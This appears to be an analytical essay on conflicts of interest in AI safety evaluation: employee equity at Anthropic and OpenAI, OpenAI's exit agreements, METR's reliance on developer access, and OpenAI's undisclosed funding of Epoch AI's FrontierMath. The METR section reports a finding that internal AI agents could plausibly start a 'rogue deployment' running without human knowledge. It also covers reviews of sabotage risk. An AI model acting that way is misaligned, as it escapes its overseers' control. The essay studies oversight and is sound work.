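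Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so the company occasionally arranges sales to investors. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports that the buyers were outside investors, the price valued the company at around $350 billion, and sellers needed at least a year's service. The maximum was about 1.7% of the company. OpenAI had arranged a $6.6 billion sale the year before, at a valuation of $500 billion, according to People Matters' *Anthropic launches $5bn–$6bn share sale for current and former employees*. A company that decides when these sales happen and who can take part keeps some influence over former employees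 who still hold shares.

After a company lists, a lock-up stops insiders from selling all their shares at once. Anthropic's lock-up releases shares in many stages over the months after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. From then on, most employees must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the sale goes through. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the founders can't sell most of their stock for a year.

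These trading plans let managers share sensitive information more freely, because staff can't rush to sell after hearing it. But a researcher who finds a serious problem with a model also can't quickly sell their shares to judge it without a stake.

The sums are large even for ordinary employees. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025). That was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology firms in the year before they went public. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders' shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer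 price, the average for everyone else is nearer $17 million. Holdings also differ widely between early and recent recruits.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, in an agreement that also barred them from revealing that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Willison (2024) quotes the Vox report that made these terms public on 17 May.

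Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be free to criticize OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". According to Business Insider, Vox then published company documents from April 2023, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over the shares. Altman is responsible for the clause because he signed it, though he may not have read or remembered it.

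On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company apologized and promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Under the terms of that message, Kokotajlo should have kept his shares after all. OpenAI also released former staff from their promises not to criticize it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox reports, has said that this exception covers Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders.

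The threat of losing shares could keep people quiet even if, as OpenAI says, it never took any back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of its former employees from these clauses, so signing must have been common. Some of them probably had nothing critical to say, but the agreements made it impossible to tell who had been silenced. They also hid the evidence an outsider would need to decide whether safety staff were leaving because they kept losing arguments.

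Kokotajlo's refusal proves that equity doesn't silence everyone, but it is little evidence of how most people behave when speaking would cost them most of what they own. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes compensating people who give up equity in order to speak. It suggests that they should still lose something, since a sacrifice makes them more credible. A compensation fund would replace one conflict of interest with another if it rewarded only the criticisms its donors liked.

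### The debate over Carlsmith's shares

The exit agreements threatened people who had already left, but owning shares may more subtly distort the judgment of those who stay. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, before joining Anthropic to help write the description of how Claude should think and behave. In November 2025, he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) why he was joining a company whose technology he thought had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He recognized that his equity brought "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

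A reader named Adam asked why he would take the equity at all. Adam argued that people who evaluate an AI company's models should first make sure they won't lose a fortune if they find that further training or release is unsafe, and that staff with influence over risk assessments should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies. Another reply in the thread gave the main reason to worry even about honest people. The evidence on AI risk is so ambiguous that nobody is likely to face an obvious choice between money and human survival. They will face a borderline test result that an honourable person can find a respectable reason to read either way.

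An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company defended taking them. The employee could not recall ever thinking about the shares' value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They accepted that friends, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being well informed biased them, but thought the shares added only a tiny fraction to this bias. They also thought that giving the money to good causes was worth the remaining risk.

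Carlsmith took a position between the two. He agreed that the conflict was real, and worse for leaders, who have more shares and more influence. But he also wanted to donate, help his family, fund his own projects and be free to change jobs. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his role or influence changed. By then, he may own much more equity and be less inclined to give it up.

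### How much can people know about their own bias?

The employee could not remember thinking about money, but this is weak evidence either way, because someone under moral seduction would report the same thing as someone free of bias. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt the claim.

The valuation experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman support another part of the employee's case, that money is not the only source of bias. If an assigned role can bias people's judgment in a laboratory, working among friends on a shared mission could well bias it more than owning shares does. But this is a reason to guard against both influences, and equity is much easier to remove than friendships.

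Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith published his views, a step that may be more useful than introspection. He wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race. He also negotiated the right to go on writing about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his own work there. Readers can therefore compare his later opinions with the ones he published before he joined. He reasonably declined to promise that his views would never move towards those of his colleagues. If they do, readers will still have to work out whether he learned something or drifted.

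A company could collect better evidence by giving the same test results to two groups of its own reviewers, one with shares and one without, and comparing their verdicts. Griffin and Tang studied a similar internal comparison at a credit rating agency. The company's experiment would be imperfect, because people who agree to go without shares may already be more worried about AI, but it would be much more informative than asking reviewers whether they feel biased.

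### What a delay costs the person who recommends it

Suppose a safety researcher owns $5 million of shares and must judge whether to delay a model. The delay would cut the share price by 10%. The table compares what recommending the delay would cost the researcher under several forms of pay, ignoring tax. "Match" means that the company adds its own shares to an employee's gift.

| Form of pay | Researcher loses | Charities lose |
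|---|---|---|
| $5 million already paid in cash | $0 | $0 |
| $5 million in shares, none pledged | $500,000 | $0 |
| All shares pledged, no match | $0 | $500,000 |
| Half pledged, company gives three shares for each one | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A quarter pledged, company gives one share for each one | $375,000 | $250,000 |

The last two rows use the matching terms that Anthropic staff described in the thread under Carlsmith's essay. The more generous match is for relatively early employees. Pledging reduces the researcher's own loss, but the match can increase the total at stake.

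Whether a pledge weakens the temptation depends on how much the researcher cares about the charities. Let $V$ be the value of the shares, $d$ the fall in price, $p$ the pledged fraction and $m$ the number of shares the company adds for each one given. If the researcher values a dollar for charity at $a$ dollars of their own, the delay costs them the equivalent of

$$dV\,[(1-p) + a\,p(1+m)]$$

Without a pledge or a plan to donate, it would cost them $dV$. The pledge therefore lowers the stake only if $a(1+m) < 1$. With three shares added for each one, $a$ must be below a quarter. Someone who gives away half their wealth probably cares about the cause more than that, in which case the pledge raises their stake. Concern for the charities may also be harder to resist than greed, because people can admit to it without embarrassment.

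The Anthropic employee accepted that pledged money still creates some bias, but argued that giving up their own shares would change little. Colleagues own far more equity and support similar causes, so the employee would have nearly the same charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without owning shares. This is a good argument that one person's divestment does little to reduce their bias when their colleagues fund similar causes. But it also implies that the conflict extends beyond shareholders to anyone whose favourite charities expect Anthropic money.

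The researcher also loses the $500,000 only if the price stays down until they sell. Someone who will hold the shares for five years has little to lose from a month's delay, but a lot to lose if the company stops training advanced models altogether. Share prices also move a lot for other reasons. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $88.30 on the next, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so a holding worth $5 million at the first close lost about $456,000 in a day. The researcher has no control over such falls, but can prevent the loss from a delay by finding that the model is safe.

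Shares can also make people more careful. If a premature release might cause an accident that cut the share price by 60%, the researcher would stand to lose $3 million. Financially, they should recommend the delay when the chance of the accident exceeds one in six ($500,000 ÷ $3,000,000). Someone with cash and no shares lacks this financial reason for caution. But a shareholder can lose no more than the full value of their shares, however many people an accident harms. The public would suffer damage that the share price doesn't reflect, so it might want to delay even if the chance were one in a hundred.

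### Cash pay and divestment

Paying safety staff in cash would remove the direct link between their verdicts and their wealth. Carlsmith distinguishes several versions. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay comparable. If it did neither, safety staff could face informal pressure to refuse equity and accept a large pay cut. He worries that lower pay would drive strong researchers who care about both safety and money to build more powerful models instead, which could leave the safety team less biased but also less capable.

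Paying safety staff a comparable amount in cash instead of shares avoids most of this problem, and Anthropic could afford it. Five hundred safety staff at OpenAI's average of $1.5 million each would cost $750 million a year, less than 1% of the cash Anthropic held in June 2026. Compensating them for missed growth in the shares is harder. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and its listing in November, so researchers who took cash in the spring would have watched colleagues with shares become much richer, and some would see that as a pay cut.

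Divestment works for people who already own shares, but the trading rules slow it down, and a sale doesn't always reduce the seller's stake. Staff in the thread believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier sales to exercise more options, which left them with more shares. Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell. Many employees seem to want to own more of the company, so a voluntary scheme would probably attract those who least need to divest.

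Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares can also weaken their influence inside the company. One commenter pointed out that colleagues may listen more readily to a researcher who recommends a delay if it would hurt the researcher's own shares too. But outsiders tend to find a warning easier to trust from someone with nothing to gain, since many already suspect that AI companies exaggerate danger for publicity. A company might therefore want some reviewers with shares and some without.

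These schemes do little if they cover only the people who write the safety reports. The executives who act on those reports own the most shares, and a researcher paid in cash still depends on those executives for promotion, computing power and a job.

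## METR, an evaluator that takes no fees but needs access

Researchers outside a developer don't rely on its executives for pay or promotion. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that is probably the best-known outside evaluator of advanced AI, also refuses developers' money. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But most of this work requires developers to give METR access to unreleased models and confidential information.

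### What METR does and what developers give it

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit that Paul Christiano ran. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026), the centre hired Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, to lead the project. The team became a separate organization in December 2023, and Barnes is now its chief executive. METR's most widely cited research measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete on their own.

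METR's people have ties to the companies they assess. The staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Infobae notes, and some of them could still own shares in their old employers. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR also has an intellectual stake, because it developed an early version of the idea that a developer's safeguards should depend on measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies that build on it. METR now reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes under such a policy. Even without being paid, it has reason to hope that the system it helped to invent works.

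Developers give METR access to models and what METR calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for use. METR uses the free tokens for engineering and general research as well as evaluations, so they work like an in-kind donation, but METR doesn't give their value in its funding statement. Donations could replace the free tokens for models already on sale, but they couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

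METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks each one as a partnership or as work without company involvement. Nineteen were partnerships. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. All 19 partnerships involved OpenAI or Anthropic, and only one also involved Google and Meta. Elon Musk's company xAI has also given METR access and tokens, but the list includes no assessment of its models. Readers can therefore learn much more from METR about OpenAI and Anthropic than about other developers, and a developer whose models can't be downloaded can avoid a bad review by not inviting METR.

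### How METR's terms changed

METR's list begins with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Some people came to believe that METR officially oversaw the laboratories and would warn the public if it found something alarming. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, posted by May 2024, writing that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would inform a release. METR also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks), which can bring out hidden abilities, and it never tested the version OpenAI released.

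The misunderstanding had made METR look good and made the developers look more closely supervised than they were. METR gave up some prestige by correcting it, and the correction did not help the developers that give it access.

In some later evaluations, METR could publish its findings but first had to submit certain reports to the company for review and approval. A company can benefit from that power without using it, because an author who knows the company must approve a draft may leave out anything the company might remove.

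METR had more access by the autumn of 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage (METR, 2025). Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages mattered. METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it thought its methods would fail against a developer that tried to game the review.

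On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had brought six METR researchers into its offices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, describes the terms. The researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes and can only ask it to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says Anthropic has the authority to require redactions, not just request them.

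| Work | Control over publication |
|---|---|
| Pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| Certain later evaluations | The company reviewed and approved METR's report |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No veto, but each company approved the use of its non-public information |
| Researchers inside Anthropic, October 2026 | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories, on which METR may comment |

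METR has gained some freedom to publish, though one would expect it to have lost freedom if it had gradually bent to the companies that supply its access. The most likely reason is that developers now need METR more. In September 2026, Dario Amodei publicly named it as a suitable outside evaluator. METR is so far the only organization in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit in the lowest tier, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. In Emerson's terms, the gap between METR's dependence on Anthropic and Anthropic's dependence on METR has narrowed. The gap could widen again if other organizations learn to do the same work or if Anthropic cares less about outside approval.

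Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whom a bank can't send home, METR's researchers are there by invitation. Press reports in September described an eight-week agreement. If the October arrangement is the same length, METR will soon need Anthropic's consent to stay. The closer contact also brings social pressure, which the Anthropic employee who defended owning shares considered a greater source of bias than equity.

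### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how METR's need for access affects its work. The report assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft without asking for their approval, and it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

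METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. METR considers the lack of a company veto a real improvement on earlier arrangements. It admits that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability and lists several weaknesses.

Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay. METR names four participants, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew.

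This could distort what the public sees. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies deserve a bad report, and half of those 20 leave after reading it while all the others stay. Readers then see 10 bad reports and 80 good ones, so 11% are bad instead of 20%, even though METR wrote every report honestly. The option to leave could also soften a report when nobody leaves, because METR knows that pressing a company too hard might make it leave. METR could publish how many companies started the process without naming those that left, but there are so few frontier developers that readers would probably guess which ones they were.

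The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting one. It says companies removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, and that it didn't flag these cuts. If a company disliked those claims, the cuts would have made the published report milder than the evidence METR had seen, without making its conclusions wrong.

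METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful editor would cut such a claim about anyone. But METR doesn't mention a similar rule for compliments, and it would be worrying if it had kept equally weak ones. Moore and colleagues would expect some asymmetry between how METR treats criticism and praise.

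METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. All four companies had reason to want this, since any of them might have come last, so their rivalry gave METR no protection on this point. Readers lost the information that would have put the most pressure on the weakest company to improve.

METR says that its work requires strong relationships with developers, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions during it. Nobody had run such a process before, and the companies' staff put substantial effort into working out how to do it. METR says it still stands by its claims and conclusions, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what assessors and the public get to see.

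That assurance deserves some weight, because most of the weaknesses concern how much readers learn, not whether the central conclusion is true. Unconscious bias could produce the same assurance, but METR can say what it gave up and why, which is typical of a deliberate compromise. Because METR also disclosed the direction of the pressure, readers can reasonably treat the published criticisms as a minimum.

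A commenter on METR's online summary argued, in line with Emerson, that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Access also helps METR raise money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a six-page update for donors, called the project the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far and stressed its "unprecedented access". It linked to the full report but did not mention the silent exits or the omitted claims. An evaluator that lost its access could therefore also lose some of its appeal to donors.

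### What staff may say in public

METR's confidentiality promises also limit what its researchers say outside its reports. Under the rules METR described in February 2026, staff may not base comments about developers on non-public information. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at certain tasks. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that a particular laboratory has nothing close to some capability. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model is considered a mistake, because listeners could work out by elimination where it does have access.

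No developer would share its secrets without rules of this kind, but they mean that the outsiders who know most about a developer are among the least free to talk about it. Unlike the self-censorship that Egeland and Pelopidas found in nuclear think tanks, METR's limits are written down and apply to everyone. Readers can therefore infer very little from a METR researcher's silence about a company, since the researcher may be satisfied, worried or just following the policy.

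### Findings that developers would not welcome

METR has published criticism of the developer it works with most closely. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion, though the conclusion could still be correct. The criticism concerned something important to Anthropic, which relies on such reports to show that it understands the risks of its models, even more so since it dropped the pause commitment.

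Anthropic did not end the relationship after the review appeared on 8 May. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next risk report on 5 November. In between, its six researchers moved into Anthropic's offices. This is good evidence that an evaluator can make one clear criticism without losing access. It is weaker evidence about other developers, or about a finding that would delay a release. Anthropic had a particular reason to tolerate criticism, because a reviewer that never found fault would add little to Anthropic's credibility.

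METR has also published results that were awkward for the whole industry. It ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects. METR (2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. The result was inconvenient for people who expected AI to speed up its own development soon, probably including some of METR's supporters. But the trial didn't need non-public models, so no developer could have stopped it by refusing access. The trial is evidence that METR publishes results its backers may not like, but it is weak evidence of how METR behaves when a company could shut it out.

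### Donations and the rule on laboratory staff

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large institutional support came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organization TED. Other listed supporters include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and several pooled funds. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has also contributed, and a contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of METR's income.

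In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled this to an "annualized" $142 million. This is misleading because donors often spread a commitment over several years, and the next six months may not match these.

METR once accepted gifts from individual employees of AI laboratories, though it excluded senior decision-makers and required that such gifts make up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The stricter rule is expensive because many Anthropic employees have become very rich and plan to give away billions, some of it to the causes METR works on. METR also has to compete for researchers with frontier AI companies, where pay has risen steeply. It has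 not loosened the rule, which is evidence that it isn't drifting towards its sources of money.

METR's ban, as worded, doesn't mention former employees, or investors who never worked for a developer. METR promises to reduce other conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in the assessments they affect. Protos quotes METR's policy as stating that METR has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Outsiders could in principle check the claim about payment, but striving for broad funding sets no limit on how much a single donor may give.

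### Kevin Bass's allegation

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's proposal, the Substack author Kevin Bass attacked METR's independence in a post on X, arguing that it depends financially on Anthropic's success (Bass, 2026). According to Bass, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic stock now worth over $7 billion into the Good Ventures Foundation, which finances the organizations that finance METR. Bass concluded that METR could not risk harming Anthropic and was "on Anthropic's payroll", and he called for a Congressional investigation. Protos reported that the post drew nearly 5 million views, but said it had not verified the claims. World Journal's *稱找第三方評鑑風險 X用戶：Anthropic自導自演AI末日論* also described them as unconfirmed.

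Moskovitz confirmed the first link in the chain, his Anthropic holding, when he replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". That also means he can't profit personally from a lenient evaluation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing, as Protos describes it, doesn't show where the shares are. It reports assets of $10.1 billion and lists hundreds of public stocks, but it groups private investments under general headings and never mentions Anthropic.

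Bass's valuation probably comes from an estimate by Forbes that the donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026,

$$0.008 \times \$965\text{ billion} \approx \$7.7\text{ billion}$$

which is a ceiling and not a measurement. Bass also says the stock makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Suppose the $10.1 billion in the filing included the shares at Forbes' earlier estimate of $500 million, and that nothing else in the portfolio changed. The total would then be 10.1 − 0.5 + 7.7 = $17.3 billion, and the Anthropic stake about 45% of it. That is a very large share for one company but not a majority, though the rise in Anthropic's value since May could have made it one.

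The link between Good Ventures and METR is the weakest. METR's list of donors doesn't include Good Ventures, Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that works closely with Good Ventures. But the list ends with "many others", and METR's confidentiality policy covers some information about funding. The list also includes pooled funds, which combine money from many people, so some of Moskovitz's wealth could reach METR through one of them. In 2022, when METR was still a team at the Alignment Research Center, Coefficient Giving also recommended grants of about $1.5 million to the center.

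METR also openly lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Bass's post doesn't mention him. METR has therefore very probably received some money from people whose wealth depends partly on Anthropic, but this is far from proving that it would collapse without them. Foundations such as Packard and Pew have no obvious need for Anthropic to prosper, and an organization with many funders can survive the loss of one.

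Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, responded to the allegation by saying that the shares had not literally gone to his organization. Protos notes that Good Ventures and Coefficient are legally separate, but that Good Ventures was Coefficient's founding partner. Berger's correction doesn't rule out influence, since an adviser can direct a foundation's money without owning its assets. A commenter replied to Berger by citing the marriage between Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, and argued that it would be an obvious conflict if any of Coefficient's board members were large donors to METR, but offered no evidence that any were.

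World Journal reports Barnes's statement that METR takes no money from frontier laboratories but accepts computing power from them to analyse unreleased models. So the claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is false in the ordinary sense. Bass's accusation that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism spreads alarm about AI with the same money has more support, though it concerns journalism rather than METR. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but insists that donors don't control its reporting.

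Bass's theory is also very hard to test against METR's published work. He argues that METR must protect Anthropic, but also that alarm about AI helps Anthropic by creating hype and a demand for regulation, so a reassuring report could count as protection and a frightening one as publicity. Nobody has shown that METR treats Anthropic more gently than OpenAI or Google in comparable circumstances, which would support the theory. METR's May 2026 review is some evidence that it doesn't, although one review can't establish how METR treats Anthropic in general.

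METR says the companies' control over access affected the design of its report and some of its editorial decisions. This influence is better documented than the one Bass looked for, in money that may pass through several organizations before it reaches METR. If Congress investigated, it could learn more from the unredacted private reports of spring 2026 than from tracing Moskovitz's shares.

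## Epoch AI and other evaluators that developers pay

Some evaluators take money directly from developers rather than through foundations. One is Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. OpenAI paid Epoch to write a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, and the public learned of the payment only on the day OpenAI announced a record score on it.

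### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Epoch approached several possible funders for a set of very hard math problems. Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns the problems and can see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

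More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025, says they signed confidentiality agreements and had to avoid email and common online editors. The post suggests that most of them believed only Epoch would ever hold the questions and answers.

Epoch announced the benchmark on 7 November 2024 without naming its sponsor. It had asked OpenAI for permission to name it, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting its o3 model on 20 December. About seven hours before the presentation, Epoch posted a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support". OpenAI then announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with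 o3*. Epoch still hadn't told the public that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

Several contributors objected once they found out. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who contributed significantly to the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access. Most of them were unsure they would have contributed if they had known, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). The forum post added that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit with safety donors than they would ask for on an OpenAI project.

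Others worried that the benchmark would speed up the progress it was supposed to measure. A company that holds the problems can benefit without training on them, by scoring dozens of small experimental models and keeping whichever design changes raise the score. An outside test of each finished model would help the company's engineers much less. One person who made this argument said some contributors probably thought they were building a warning system for dangerous capabilities.

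Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied under the post that "we made a mistake" and should have negotiated harder. He wrote that the contract had specifically barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch was more critical of itself in its formal statement, where it conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

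### The second o3 score

In January 2025 Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. He also said Epoch was still developing the holdout set, which Besiroglu had written about as though it already existed.

Epoch published its own result on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The o3 that OpenAI had just released to the public solved about 10% of the problems. *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* quotes Epoch's possible explanations for OpenAI's higher score. OpenAI might have used better supporting software, given the model more computing power per problem, or tested it on a different set of problems, since the November 2024 version had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290.

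The selection can't account for the whole gap, at least if the larger set included the smaller one. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Even if the same system had failed every one of the 110 added problems, it would have scored

$$\frac{45}{290} \approx 15.5\%$$

so the model or the way OpenAI ran it must have differed too. OpenAI had said as much in December, when its research chief, Mark Chen, attributed the figure to "aggressive test-time compute settings". Its published results also included a lower score that matched what Epoch later found. The 25% was a flattering headline figure, but the April test doesn't show that OpenAI made it up.

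The April test also doesn't settle whether OpenAI gained an unfair advantage from seeing the problems, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290. Comparing a model's score on those problems with its score on the holdout set is more informative. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The forum post describes this as believable for o3, since work on the problems began only around September 2024. That reasoning doesn't apply to later models, and Sevilla has acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence" in its FrontierMath results.

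Epoch therefore failed to disclose properly, but there is little sign that it skewed the measurement. Four months after the launch, it published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's. The secrecy did favour OpenAI, which could present its record on what looked like an independent test. Epoch knowingly agreed not to name OpenAI in exchange for the money. The contract didn't require it to hide that some AI company was paying, yet Epoch did not tell all the contributors. That may have been carelessness, but Epoch also had a reason not to tell them, because some would probably have refused to take part.

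Glazer wrote that OpenAI had "no incentive to lie about internal benchmarking performances". A company that needs investors and customers plainly has some incentive to report high scores, even if the risk of exposure outweighs it. He may have had that risk in mind, or the working relationship with OpenAI may have made him charitable. He gave the remark as a personal opinion, and Epoch ran its own test anyway.

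Epoch has since promised to name sponsors before it releases a benchmark, inform every contributor, keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4, which it also owns. This time Epoch disclosed the commission, and its *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a private holdout set of 20 problems. That is 40% of the total, compared with 17% for the original benchmark.

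### Epoch's funders

OpenAI's payment was probably a small part of Epoch's income. A reader of the forum post used job advertisements and rates per problem to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Even the higher figure is only 15% of the roughly $13.4 million in gifts that Epoch lists up to the end of 2024. Epoch could have survived without the contract, although FrontierMath might not have existed in the same form. This helps explain why Besiroglu thought Epoch could have held out for better terms.

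A single donor matters far more. Epoch AI's *Funders* names every gift of $70,000 or more, and the amounts add up as follows.

| Source | Total listed, 2022 to October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,246,000 | 2.5% |
| Five other donors | $965,000 | 1.9% |

Nearly half of Coefficient's total came from one $22.7 million grant in October 2026, but Coefficient's share was already 93% before that month. The table leaves out smaller gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size, and Epoch's income from clients, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's whole income must be lower than 96%. But for that share to fall to half, the omitted income would have to total about $45.6 million, which is hard to believe if Epoch's best-known contract brought in at most $2 million.

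Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning implies that Coefficient has much more power over Epoch than any developer does, because Epoch would struggle to replace Coefficient's funding. Coefficient has its own ties to Anthropic. The pressure it puts on Epoch differs in kind from OpenAI's, since a general grant doesn't give the funder ownership of the results.

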